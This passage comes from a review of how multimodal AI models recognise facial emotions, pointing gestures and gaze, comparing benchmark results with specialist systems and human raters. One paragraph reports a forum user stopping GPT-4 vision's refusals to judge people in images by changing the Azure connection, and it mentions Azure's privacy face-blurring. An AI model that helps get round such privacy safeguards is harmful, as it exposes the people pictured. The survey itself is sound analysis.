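The tests differ in wording and sometimes in the list of labels, but such differences don't normally lower scores by 40 points. Something specific to the FERBench run must have kept the two models from using the faces.

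The most likely candidate is the service that passed the pictures on. OpenAI's models are available both from OpenAI and through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft has stated that Azure blurs faces before GPT-4 Turbo with Vision processes a picture, to stop the model from identifying people. In a post on Microsoft's support forum, *Azure GPT endpoints with vision capabilities have faces in the image blurred*, De Angeli (2025) reported that GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini on Azure would describe a person's posture but not their expression and, when asked, answered that the face was blurry. The same models described the expression when De Angeli used OpenAI's own service. A Microsoft moderator replied that Azure blurs faces in every picture and that customers cannot turn this off.

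This would explain both the complaints about blur and a score equal to that of a blind program. It might even explain the one small difference between the two models: GPT-5 scored 16 on happiness and GPT-4o scored 1, and a broad smile is the expression most likely to remain recognizable after blurring. However, the explanation is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues state only that they used the official services for the closed models and do not name Azure. Sending the same pictures through OpenAI's own service would settle the question.

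Alternatively, the models may have been following a rule against judging people's emotions. Developers have imposed such limits. In September 2023, Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* warned blind users of its app that OpenAI's engine might blur faces or leave out descriptions of them for privacy reasons. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *How do you get around "Sorry, I can't help with identifying …"?*, users of GPT-4 with vision complained that it refused to make assumptions about people in images. One of them stopped the refusals by changing how the program connected to Azure, so here too the refusals depended on the service as well as the model. *EmoNet-Face* (2025) asked models to rate the emotions in 2,500 images of faces. GPT-4o completed the task in one set-up and rejected it in another, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned empty answers in one of the two.

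But a refusal or an empty answer isn't a label, and GPT-4o gave FERBench thousands of valid labels. A cautious model might choose "neutral" as the least presumptuous label, but that wouldn't easily explain why GPT-4o named emotions freely for Wu and colleagues. Whatever the cause, the 23% measures something other than GPT-4o's or GPT-5's ability to read faces, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI's models are worse at this than Google's.

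### Specialist models on the same faces

On the datasets in FERBench, specialist models trained on images from the same dataset clearly outperform general multimodal models. DAN, a neural network published in 2021, has a reported accuracy of about 90% on RAF-DB, 62% on AffectNet with eight labels and 53% on SFEW 2.0. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 17, 14 and 6 points lower. Training on such data also closes most of the gap for multimodal models. UniFER-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that Zhang and colleagues trained this way, reached 88.7% on RAF-DB and 68.8% overall.

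Specialist models lose much of their advantage when they are tested on faces from a collection they weren't trained on. *Learning Transferable Facial Emotion Representations* compares several methods in this way. Those trained on AffectNet scored 56–73% on RAF-DB, and those trained on RAF-DB scored 43–52% on AffectNet, about what the better multimodal models in FERBench score without training on either collection. *An Evaluation of a Visual Question Answering Strategy* (2025) reports a sharper fall for ResEmoteNet, which led the field on several of these collections. After training on RAF-DB, it scored only 27% on AffectNet with seven labels and 35% on FERPlus.

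Collections of face photographs differ in lighting, picture quality and what the annotators called "anger", and a specialist model learns the particular features of its training collection along with the expressions. A multimodal model has been trained on a far wider range of pictures but less on any one set of labels. If a company's photographs don't resemble those in the public collections, a specialist model's published score is a poor guide to how well it will work on them.

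Salas-Cáceres and colleagues compared specialist networks, small open multimodal models and the commercial program FaceReader 10 on four sets of acted expressions. WSEFEP and ADFES contain photographs of posed expressions at full intensity. RAVDESS and CREMA-D contain short videos of actors speaking a sentence with a given emotion. None of the systems analysed movement, so the researchers classified each video frame separately and gave the clip its most frequent label. The table lists accuracy.

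| System | WSEFEP (photos) | ADFES (photos) | RAVDESS (video) | CREMA-D (video) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceReader 10 | 96.2% | 98.7% | 36.8% | 14.9% |
| DAN, trained on AffectNet | 86.7% | 90.9% | 60.5% | 48.7% |
| FaceLLM (multimodal, trained on faces) | 74.8% | 78.4% | 44.1% | 43.5% |
| SmolVLM (multimodal, general) | 66.7% | 64.1% | 40.8% | 31.4% |
| BLIP-2 (multimodal, general) | 38.1% | 36.6% | 29.6% | 28.3% |

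Speech is probably part of the reason for the collapse on video. An actor who says a sentence angrily opens, rounds and closes the mouth, so many single frames look like surprise or no particular emotion. FaceReader's 14.9% on CREMA-D is stranger, because it is below the 16.7% expected from guessing among six emotions. Even its F1 for happiness fell to 27 there, from 84 on RAVDESS, while every other system stayed above 60. The researchers had joined the recordings into one long file, and a fault in how the program handled them seems at least as likely as a real inability. An earlier study that they cite is easier to interpret: FaceReader 8 scored 97% on standardised photographs and 31% on film stills from SFEW, 16 points below Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on SFEW 2.0.

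The small multimodal models had the same weaknesses as the models in FERBench. All of them recognised happiness, often perfectly. SmolVLM had an F1 of 0 for fear on all four sets, and PaliGemma 2 and BLIP-2 never scored above 4. These models are far smaller than the commercial ones, and the results don't transfer to Gemini or Claude.

*Multimodal Video Emotion Recognition with Reliable Reasoning Priors*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), compares larger models with specialist systems on MER2024, a set of video clips with sound and subtitles. GPT-4o scored 58.4% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 71.8%, while a basic specialist system that combines face, voice and words scored 77.5%. The researchers' own version reached 84.7% using written analyses from a Gemini model, which listed the action units, tone of voice and meaning of the words in each clip. A general model can therefore improve a specialist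 system even when it is less accurate on its own. The researchers' system scored 66.3% with only the pictures and 74.2% with only the sound, so the sound was more informative than the face in these clips.

### Models and people

The most familiar test for comparing models with people is Reading the Mind in the Eyes. Participants see 36 black-and-white photographs of the eye region and pick one of four words, such as "jealous", for each, so guessing would get 9 right on average. According to *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions*, an early study of chatbots, people normally get 26 to 30 right, and a score below 22 suggests a serious impairment.

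Akben, Gude and Ajjan (2025), in *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts*, gave GPT-4o the test 100 times in February 2025 and compared its results with those of 17,680 people. They also used a newer version, which 9,295 people had taken, with 37 colour photographs of people of several races.

| Test | People | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Eyes test | 71% | 89% | 91% |
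| Multiracial version | 62% | 81% | 85% |

On the original test, 89% is about 32 of the 36 pictures, above the normal human range. The Eyes test dates from 2001 and its answers are easy to find online, so GPT-4o may have seen some of them in training. Memorization can't easily explain its whole lead over people, though, because researchers published the multiracial version only in 2024 and the lead was just as large there. The results in the column with examples are less reliable because Akben and colleagues drew the ten examples, with their answers, at random from the test's own pictures. The human average also includes people who were hardly trying, since the lowest score on the original test was 11%, less than half of what guessing gives.

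The ranking reversed when Akben and colleagues let groups vote. They drew groups of 5 to 90 people, or of 5 to 90 runs of GPT-4o, and took each group's most common answer for each picture. Groups of people beat groups of GPT-4o runs, and mixed groups with one GPT-4o answer for every ten human ones did best. Voting helps people more because they make different mistakes, while runs of one model mostly repeat the same ones. Suppose 40% of people choose the right word for a picture and the others split 25%, 20% and 15% among the wrong ones. A single person is then usually wrong, but a vote of 90 people is usually right. If GPT-4o picks the same wrong word in 45 of 50 runs, adding more runs will not correct it.

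On whole faces, the models' results depend heavily on the model. In the NimStim test, GPT-4o labelled 86% of the photographs correctly, Gemini 2.0 Experimental 84% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 74%. EMHIC Global also gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that subtracts what chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement with the official labels and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.83, and the summary describes the two leading models as comparable to human raters. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a wider spread on other emotion recognition tasks, where GPT-4o averaged 83%, a group of people from Milan 67%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%. GPT-4o's lead over the Milan group was not statistically significant.

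The same GPT-4o got only 49–63% on photographs from the web, mostly because those pictures are harder to read. The makers of standard sets select for clear expressions. For WSEFEP, 120 people applied to pose, the makers chose 30 of them, and independent judges then rated the pictures so that the makers could keep those on which the judges agreed most. Everyday photographs go through no such selection, and people find them difficult too. The organisers of the contest behind FER2013 estimated human accuracy on its images at about 65%, only a few points above GPT-4o's 61.1%. GPT-4o is therefore roughly level with people on both kinds of picture, even though its accuracy falls from 86% to 61%.

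### The newest models

Few results exist for the models of mid-2026, and they come from a small test. AIMultiple, an industry analyst that updated its results in November 2026, showed 12 models 70 photographs of faces, ten for each of seven labels, and asked about each photograph five times. The table shows the results for four of the 12 models.

| Model | All | Happy | Neutral | Fear | Anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
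| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 67% | 100% | 68% | 54% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64% | 90% | 88% | 44% | 30% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 63% | 98% | 68% | 32% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 90% | 36% | 26% | 16% |

With 70 pictures, a score of 67% has a margin of error of about 11 points, and AIMultiple found no statistically reliable difference between any two models. There is also no sign of progress during the year, since OpenAI's o4-mini scored 69% on the same pictures in January 2026.

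GPT-5.6 Sol does not default to "neutral". It gave that label to only 36% of the neutral faces, so its usual mistake is now to see an emotion on a blank face. No model refused to answer. Of the 4,200 requests, five produced an invalid answer (four truncated words and one whole paragraph), and the three Claude models labelled every face. The caution models showed in 2023 has largely gone, at least for plain multiple-choice questions about a stranger's photograph.

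AIMultiple also removed the pictures as a control. Seven models each gave the same label to all 70 items, much as GPT-4o had done in FERBench. Claude Fable 5 declined to guess every time, which is the right response to a missing picture. An earlier AIMultiple run is a closer parallel to GPT-4o's result. Every model reached through one intermediary service scored between 7% and 21%, while those reached directly scored between 51% and 63%. AIMultiple traced the low scores to the intermediary rather than the models, and has since run the picture-free control to confirm that images arrive. FERBench has no such control.

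In AIMultiple's test, the 12 models averaged 22% on anger and 89% on happiness. But the test had only ten pictures for each emotion, so one wrong label in the answer key can lower a model's score on that emotion by ten points. For one photograph labelled "anger", 59 of the 60 answers were "sadness", and all 12 models contradicted the labels of five of the 70 pictures. The models may share a bias, since they learned from similar data, or the key may be wrong. In FERBench, which has many more angry faces, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 of 49 on anger, well above its scores for contempt and disgust, so models probably recognize anger better than AIMultiple's figure suggests.

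### Action units and micro-expressions

A model can name the right emotion without having noticed the right movements. It can also misread the movements and get the emotion wrong. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, InternVL3-8B described a man's eyebrows as relaxed and his mouth as closed with no distinct curve, and concluded that he looked neutral. The photograph is labelled "sadness" and shows lowered eyebrows and mouth corners that clearly turn down. Wu and colleagues report that models invent movements, and that they sometimes describe the movements correctly but choose a label that doesn't follow from them.

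Researchers test action unit detection directly on datasets such as BP4D and DISFA, in which trained coders have marked the units in each video frame. They usually report F1 averaged over the units. The better specialist networks of the early 2020s reached about 0.65 on BP4D and slightly less on DISFA. If precision and recall are both 0.65, a network misses about a third of the movements that occur, and about a third of its detections are wrong.

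Errors of that size add up quickly in any system that reasons from movements to emotions. If a network finds each unit with a probability of 0.65 and its misses are independent, it will find all seven units of a typical frightened face only 5% of the time and all four units of a surprised one 18% of the time. This is one reason developers usually train networks to predict the emotion directly from the picture. *Facial-R1* and *FEALLM* (2025) describe multimodal models trained to name the units as well, mainly so that their explanations refer to something on the face.

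Micro-expressions are harder still to read. They are brief, involuntary facial movements that people often make when trying to hide a feeling, and they last between about 1/25 and 1/2 of a second. At one frame per second, the shortest have only a 4% chance of appearing in a frame. CASME II, a standard collection of 247 micro-expressions, uses video recorded at 200 frames per second, so even the shortest movement appears in about eight frames.

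A single frame of a micro-expression isn't enough either, because the movement is faint and a slightly raised lip could be the normal shape of the person's mouth. Specialist systems compare the face at the start of the movement with the face at its peak and measure how far each part has shifted. In the 2019 Micro-Expression Grand Challenge, the best system reached a macro-averaged F1 of about 0.79 when sorting 442 clips into negative, positive and surprised. The organisers had already cut the clips around the micro-expressions, so the systems didn't have to find them in longer recordings.

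The tests of multimodal models described above used photographs or acted clips with deliberate expressions, so they give no evidence that any of the models can detect a micro-expression.

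## Pointing and gaze

A pointing finger and a pair of eyes each define a line in space, and the target is whatever the line runs into. Reading a deictic gesture or a glance is therefore a problem in geometry. The viewer has to judge where the line starts, which way it runs and how far away the surrounding objects are. A line that is off by an angle $\theta$ misses a target at distance $d$ by

$$m=d\tan\theta$$

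A 10-degree error in the direction of a pointing gesture or gaze misses the target by about 9 cm at half a metre, 35 cm at 2 metres and 88 cm at 5 metres. On a supermarket shelf, 35 cm is three or four jars.

A picture makes the problem harder because it has no depth. A camera records a point that lies $X$ to the side and $Z$ ahead at the horizontal position $x=fX/Z$, where $f$ depends on the lens, so a point twice as far ahead and twice as far to the side appears at the same position. Suppose a customer wearing smart glasses points at a white jacket 2 metres straight ahead. Her fingertip is 50 cm in front of the glasses and 20 cm to the right, so with $f=1$ it appears at 0.4, while the white jacket appears at 0. A brown jacket 80 cm to the right of the white one on the same rail also appears at 0.4, directly behind her fingertip. In the picture, she seems to be touching the brown jacket.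 Only the slant of her finger, about 8 degrees to the left, shows that she means the white one.

Gaze is even harder to follow than pointing, because no part of the line from the eye to its target is visible. Turning an eye by 10 degrees moves the iris about 2 mm, which was roughly one pixel in Ben's video message. The head is much easier to see, and people usually turn it at least partly towards what they are looking at. But a diner can face the waiter while glancing at her empty glass.

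### Simulated hands with known targets

Smart glasses give pointing a practical use, because a wearer who asks the assistant "what is this?" will often be pointing at something. Schenck (2026) reports in *Google is officially entering its 'Hey Gemini' era* that pre-orders opened on 12 November 2026 for glasses from Google, Samsung and two eyewear brands that let the wearer talk to Gemini.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?*, built a test of this situation called EgoPoint-Bench. Most of its pictures come from a simulator. A program picks an object in a virtual room and a place to stand, normally within 3 metres of the object. It puts a camera there at eye height, gives it the wide view of smart glasses and turns it towards the object. It then adds a model of a hand to the lower part of the view and rotates the hand until the index finger points at the object.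 If $u$ is the finger's starting direction and $v$ the direction from the hand to the object, both of length 1, the smallest rotation that does this has the axis $k$ and the angle $\theta$:

$$k=\frac{u\times v}{\lVert u\times v\rVert},\qquad \theta=\arccos(u\cdot v)$$

Finally, the program draws a straight line through the virtual room from the fingertip towards the object, and discards the scene if the line hits anything else first. This guarantees that the answer key is correct, whereas a person who labels a photograph has to judge by eye.

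This produced 10,567 questions from 1,838 scenes, with 42 versions of the hand that differ in skin tone, sleeve and side of the body. Eight volunteers in smart glasses added 1,162 real examples from places such as furniture shops, zoos and streets. They pointed at things that interested them and named each one aloud so the annotators knew the target.

The questions come in three wordings. The most explicit mentions the gesture ("the object I am pointing at"), a vaguer one refers to a place ("that thing over there"), and the vaguest uses only "this". The questions cover the object's category, colour, purpose and location, and any text on it. Some are trick questions, in which the premise is false or the finger points at nothing. The answers are multiple choice, true or false, or free text, which GPT-4o graded from 0 to 1.

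| | Simulated scenes | Real photographs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.8% | 96.0% | 95.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.2% | 71.8% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.4% | 72.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 58.3% | 64.3% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 54.8% | 66.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.3% | 58.1% | 58.2% |
| Guessing | 31.1% | 28.9% | 30.2% |

The models score at least about 33 points below people. Comparing them with chance is harder, because the chance score covers only multiple-choice questions. On questions about basic attributes, Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% when it chose from a list and 33% when it answered in its own words. A model can also beat chance without following the finger, by naming whatever stands out most.

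Gemini did much better on the real photographs, although people found both kinds of picture equally easy. This may be because the volunteers chose things that had caught their attention, which tend to be prominent, whereas the simulator picks any object large enough to see, including dull ones.

### The object nearest the hand

Li, Gao and colleagues examined 400 wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B. In most of them, the model either chose an object right next to the finger instead of following the finger's direction, or ignored the gesture and chose something prominent or distant. Less often, the model found the right object but reasoned badly about it.

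A model makes the first error if it measures closeness in the flat picture. One of the real photographs shows the same problem as the example above. The user points at a white jacket, but the finger appears closer to a brown one, and both models answered wrongly. The error probably comes from ordinary training pictures, in which a hand is usually holding or touching the object that matters. A model can then answer correctly by choosing the object nearest the hand, without learning to follow the direction of the finger.

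The results for the three wordings fit this explanation. In simulated scenes, Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% on questions that mentioned pointing and about 59% on the two vaguer kinds, and Qwen3-VL-32B showed a similar gap. Mentioning the gesture should help a model that can use it. However, the explicit questions may have been harder, and on real photographs Gemini scored 73% with both "the object I am pointing at" and "this".

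Fine-tuning on the simulated scenes alone improved every open model tested. Qwen3-VL-8B's overall score rose from 58.2% to 77.8%, but the gain was much smaller on real photographs.

| Qwen3-VL-8B | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenes | 58.3% | 81.4% | 23.1 points |
| Real photographs | 58.1% | 72.0% | 13.8 points |

The fine-tuned model is therefore no better on real photographs than Gemini 3 Pro, which had no such training, and it still scores 24 points below people. Its gain on real photographs was also uneven, and much of it came from rejecting false premises more often. Its score on trick questions rose from 53% to 89%, level with people. On basic attributes such as category and colour, which depend most directly on finding the right object, its score rose only from 48% to 60%, against 96% for people.

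Models may also learn from the simulator to prefer objects near the middle of the picture. The camera turns towards the target before a small random tilt, so the target should usually be near the middle. A model that prefers central objects would do well in the simulator, and fairly well on real photographs, since people tend to face what they point at. A test with targets near the edge of the view would show whether a model can follow the finger or only prefers central objects.

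### From the hand to the target, step by step

A different way to test pointing is to ask the model to draw a box around the target. Researchers score the box by its overlap with the correct one, called intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{\text{area of }A\cap B}{\text{area of }A\cup B}$$

In *Beyond Language*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models a picture, the position of the pointing hand and a phrase such as "that boy", and asked them to draw a box around the target. A perfect box scores 1. A box of the right size that sits a third of its width too far to the side scores 0.5, a common threshold for counting an answer as correct. On real photographs, people passed the threshold 92% of the time and Qwen3-VL-8B 70%. On questions about the target, people scored 88% and Qwen3-VL-8B 52%. The phrase makes the box task easier, because a model that ignores the hand can still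 pick one of the boys.

In *PointVG-R*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work through the geometry of pointing step by step. The model first marks the hand, then the base and tip of the pointing finger. Next, it calls a tool that draws a ray through these two points, and it receives a strip of the picture along the ray as extra input. Finally, it draws a box around the target. Training started with worked examples and continued with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for its final box and for getting the hand, finger and direction right.

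| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Average IoU |
|---|---|
| No training on the task | 0.455 |
| Fine-tuning on final boxes only | 0.598 |
| Fine-tuning on all four steps | 0.645 |
| All four steps, then reinforcement learning | 0.757 |
| People | 0.827 |

The geometry accounts for less of this improvement than the design suggests. With reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final box, the model reached 0.717. A reward for finding the hand raised that to 0.746, and rewards for the finger and the ray added just 0.011. InternVL-3.5, however, did worse when trained on the four steps than when trained on final boxes only. Generating the steps also takes time, which is a problem for glasses that have to answer immediately.

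A single photograph of a pointing gesture may leave out information that helps a model identify the target. *Do You See What I Am Pointing At?* (Choi, Miles and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 300 short videos from smart glasses, with 672 multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 scored 62.6% and Qwen3-VL-32B scored 67.5%, while guessing would score 26.2%. When InternVL3-8B was given only the frame that showed each gesture most clearly, instead of 32 evenly spaced frames, its accuracy at identifying the target fell from 66.1% to 61.3%. The rest of the movement evidently helps, perhaps because it shows the hand from slightly different angles.

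Choi and colleagues also gave the model the shape of the hand directly. A separate program estimates the 3D positions of 21 points on the hand, and a small network turns them into one extra token per frame. These tokens supply depth, which a model otherwise has to infer from the flat picture. Fine-tuning alone raised InternVL3-8B's accuracy at identifying the target from 66.1% to 68.5%. Fine-tuning with the hand tokens raised it to 75.0%, although the tokens made up less than 1% of the input.

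Distance remains a problem even with depth information, as the formula for the miss predicts. GVT3D is a specialist system that finds the target of a pointing gesture in a three-dimensional scan of a room. It scored about 70% for targets up to 3.7 metres from the person and 57.3% for targets beyond that (*GVT3D*, 2026). A version that relied on the pointing ray alone did much worse at every distance. People rarely point precisely enough for the ray alone to identify the target, so a model also needs their words.

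### Robots and glasses that avoid the problem

Developers of working systems often don't rely on the model to work out where a person is pointing or looking. *From Gaze to Guidance* (2026) describes an assistant for smart glasses with two cameras that face the wearer's eyes. Software calculates where the wearer is looking and marks the spot with a translucent red dot on the forward camera's picture. The multimodal model receives this picture and an enlarged crop around the dot, so it only has to identify what the dot covers.

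Similarly, the robot system in *GIVE* (2026) detects the joints of the user's hand and draws a ray from the index finger on the camera image before the model processes it. Such markings do not always help. When Choi and colleagues drew an arrow from the fingertip, accuracy at identifying the target rose only from 68.5% to 70.2%, and when they drew the joints of the hand, it fell to 57.1%.

In *DeicticVLA* (Yanagida, Aoki and colleagues, 2026), the user clicks on an object in the robot's camera view instead of pointing by hand, and a segmentation program outlines the object for the robot's control model. On tasks with categories of object that were not in its training, the robot succeeded every time with a click and 16.7% of the time with a spoken-style instruction such as "pick up the green block on the left". The comparison shows how much a definite target helps a robot, but gives no evidence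 that the robot could identify the same target from a pointing finger.

Models still struggle with sequences of gestures, as when a cook points at a bowl, then a shelf, and says "put this there". *Instance-anchored interaction evidence* (2026) notes that most methods for robots handle a single act of pointing in the current view. GPT-5, a general model, identified a single target in Choi and colleagues' videos 75.6% of the time but correctly answered only 53.6% of questions about the order of several targets.

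### The head against the eyes

In most photographs, a person's head and eyes point roughly the same way, so a model can correctly say where someone is looking by using either one. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, took 1,360 photographs to distinguish the two. Each shows a man at a table looking at one of two, three or four objects in front of him. In some, he held his head however felt natural. In others, he deliberately turned his head towards the object he was looking at. In the rest, he kept his head facing one object and moved only his eyes to look at the others.

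The models had to choose the object from a list. Each model answered the question 16 times for every photograph, with a different wording each time. For comparison, 59 people judged a pilot set of 900 similar photographs, which was about equally difficult. The table gives accuracy for a natural head position. GazeLLE is a specialist model for gaze following.

| | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
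|---|---|---|---|
| People (pilot photographs) | 94% | 88% | 76% |
| GazeLLE | 78% | 67% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 46% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 41% | 30% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 59% | 39% | 28% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |

With four objects on the table, GPT-5.2 was only six points better than guessing. In an earlier round with 111 models, 94 were not reliably better than guessing. However, the models did worse when the objects stood closer together, so they were not answering entirely at random. One would expect this pattern if they used the picture to make a rough estimate of direction.

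Zhang and colleagues used photographs in which the head and eyes disagreed to test which of the two the models relied on. With at least three objects on the table, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-30B chose the object in front of the man's face more often than the one he was looking at. When photographs differed only in the eyes, all the models gave the same answer more often than expected by chance. They were also more accurate when the head and eyes agreed, and their errors grew as the head's target and the eyes' target moved further apart.

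These results show a bias towards the head but leave open whether the eyes had any influence. If they did, a model's answers should drift away from the object in front of the face as the man looks further from it. The answers of GPT-4o and two smaller models drifted in this way, but those of GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-30B did not. GPT-5.2 was therefore less sensitive to the eyes than the older GPT-4o.

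None of the models behaved as if they had read the head and eye directions correctly but misunderstood what "looking at" means. A model with that problem would choose at random between the object in front of the face and the true target, regardless of how many objects were between them. GPT-4o's answers fitted a rough impression of the eyes that shifted its choice part of the way from the object in front of the face to the true target.

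### Other explanations

Zhang and colleagues checked whether image size could explain the poor scores. People saw the photographs at the same size as the models, 448 by 448 pixels, and mostly answered correctly. Larger versions didn't help GPT-5.2, which scored about 39% on 100 of the photographs at 448 pixels, 34% at 896 and 39% at 1,024.

The models' errors probably do not come from failing to match the names in the list to the objects on the table. A small multimodal model put a named object in the wrong place only 25 times in 8,000, and telling GPT-5.2 the names in order from left to right improved its score by 2 points. An unclear question probably does not explain the errors either, since explicit instructions on how to solve the task made no significant difference except to one small model, whose score changed by 0.8 points.

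The models also did worse than people when the man's head pointed straight at the target, although an accurate reading of the head would have been enough to get those photographs right. Their errors therefore come partly from estimating the direction of the head imprecisely, and partly from using little or no information from the eyes.

The researchers mainly suspect the training data, since clear pictures of eyes are rare and pictures in which the eyes and head point in different directions are rarer. This fits the argument in the section on tokens that training on captions seldom rewards an encoder for representing gaze. They also argue that splitting pictures into patches cannot be the sole cause, because GazeLLE shows the same bias, but this argument is weak because GazeLLE's encoder also works on patches.

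Better evidence comes from a training experiment in which the researchers fine-tuned GazeLLE on 70% of their photographs, including those from the pilot, and tested it on a held-out 20%.

| Test photographs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot photographs | 64% | 86% |
| Natural head position | 65% | 77% |
| Head and eyes agree | 63% | 70% |
| Head and eyes disagree | 16% | 34% |

The score on photographs in which head and eyes disagree more than doubled, to 34%, which is still low. Most of the improvement came early in training. GazeLLE keeps its general-purpose encoder frozen, so the encoder's output probably held some information about the eyes that the rest of the model had not learned to use. Accuracy on the training photographs reached 98%, so the model had largely memorised them, and the same three people appear in the training and test photographs. The experiment shows that better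 examples reduce the bias in a specialist model, but nobody has used these photographs to show that a multimodal model would respond the same way.

### Ordinary photographs

Models seem much better at reading gaze in photographs of everyday life. *Eyes on VLM* (Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark called EyeVLM. In its gaze-following task, a model receives a photograph and the position of one person's head, and must return the point at which that person is looking. The angular error is the angle, measured in the flat picture, between two lines from the head, one to the model's point and one to the correct point.

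EyeVLM also has three yes-or-no tasks about pairs of people: whether one is looking at the other's face, whether they are looking at each other, and whether they are attending to the same thing. The table compares the models with MTGS, a specialist model. The gaze-following results come from 1,000 photographs, and the other results are F1 scores on video frames.

| System | Angular error | Looking at a face | Looking at each other | Shared attention |
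|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTGS (specialist) | 11.0° | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.4° | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 22.4° | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.3° | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 14.2° | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.72 |

Gemini's angular error is about 50% larger than the specialist's, but its F1 scores on the questions about pairs of people are only 0.05 to 0.09 lower. Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues suggest that language models' broad knowledge of social situations helps them judge whether two people are in conversation. The questions about pairs also require less geometric precision. The model already has the positions of both heads, so it needs only a rough gaze direction to tell whether Anna is looking at Ben.

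The F1 scores make the models look closer to the specialist than they are. Half the examples are positive, so always answering "yes" would give an F1 of 0.67. Gemini closes roughly three-quarters of the gap between that baseline and the specialist on the two questions about looking at people, but only about 40% of it on shared attention. Qwen3-VL-32B scores barely above the baseline on two of the three tasks.

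For Qwen3-VL-8B, a prompt with instructions to reason step by step and two worked examples cut the angular error in locating a point from 48.5 to 30.7 degrees. The same approach lowered all three scores on the questions about pairs of people. Reasoning about the head, the eyes and the candidate objects in turn seems to help a model find a point, but not make judgements about two people.

The gap between these results and those of Zhang and colleagues comes mostly from differences in the photographs. People in everyday pictures generally face what they are looking at, and the target is often a prominent object or the thing in their hands. A model can do well by combining head direction with a guess about what a person in that scene would look at. In the controlled photographs, that guess is useless because every object on the table is equally likely to be the target, and the head may point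 the wrong way.

The scoring method adds to the difference. A near miss is a small error when researchers measure the angle, but a wrong answer when the model has to choose between objects. If neighbouring objects stand 20 cm apart and 60 cm from the man's eyes, they are about 18 degrees apart, so an error of more than 9 degrees can lead to the wrong one. Gemini's average error of 16 degrees would often be too large, although the comparison is loose because EyeVLM measures angles in the picture rather than in space.

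The effect of the type of photograph is clearest for GazeLLE. On the everyday pictures in EyeVLM, its angular error was 11.6 degrees, close to the 11.0 degrees of a single person measured against other people's judgements. On the controlled photographs with four objects, it scored 47%, while people scored 76%. Matching people on everyday pictures therefore does not prove that a model reads eyes as well as people do.

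General models also show signs of guessing from the scene. *VL4Gaze* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) asked models what a person in each of 1,000 everyday photographs was looking at, and in which of eight directions. GPT-5 described the target better than Claude Opus 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was the worst of the three on direction. Its average error was 44.8 degrees, compared with 28.8 for Gemini and 90 for random guessing. If GPT-5 had identified targets by following the eyes, it would not have been the best at describing them and the worst on direction.

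*LookAnything* (November 2026) tested more recent models. Averaged over its five multiple-choice tasks on gaze, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 0.77, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.75 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.64, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the models had to mark the point where a person was looking, Gemini 3.7 Flash missed by 0.13 on average, with each side of the picture scaled to length 1, compared with 0.18 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.19 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's models have clearly improved, but these results do not show whether the newest model has started to use the eyes.

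Specialist models are still better at the simpler task of judging whether the target is in the picture. *PAGE* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.81 for Gemini 3.5 Flash on one video collection, compared with 0.90 for the paper's own specialist model. A system can also combine the two kinds of model. In *Nunchi* (2026), a multimodal model receives a specialist's estimate of the gaze as text, together with cues from the conversation, and works out which person in the group is being looked at.

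## Hand gestures, mime and small body movements

Unlike pointing, most gestures have no target elsewhere in the scene. Their meaning comes from the movement itself, as when the baseball fan's hand traces a high arc, or from a convention, as with the umpire's sign for "safe". Spoken words, nearby objects and the setting often convey the same meaning, so a model that relies on them can seem to understand the gesture. The most informative tests therefore remove some of these clues.

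### Gestures that depict a word

People move their hands a great deal while talking, but few of the movements depict anything. For *Recognizing Co-Speech Gestures in-the-Wild*, Hegde, Prajwal and Zisserman (2026) listed English words that speakers might plausibly act out, such as "spiral", "expand" and "push". They cut four-second clips around these words from YouTube lectures, talk shows and interviews, and used software to discard clips in which the hands were still or out of view. Five annotators then judged whether the speaker's gesture depicted the word. Iconic and metaphoric gestures counted, as did pointing that went with a particular word, but beat gestures and fidgeting did not. Of the 139,503 clips in the resulting dataset, Gesture Recognition in the Wild (GRW), only 17,340, about one in eight, contain a depicting gesture.

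How often speakers act out a word depends on the word. They did so in about 68% of the clips for "bye" and 1% of those for "look". They also act out the same word in different ways. For "spiral", some people draw the shape with one hand and others with two, vertically or horizontally. For "shrink", speakers bring their hands together, pinch their fingers or press their palms. The same gesture can also go with different words, such as a wave with "hello" or "bye".

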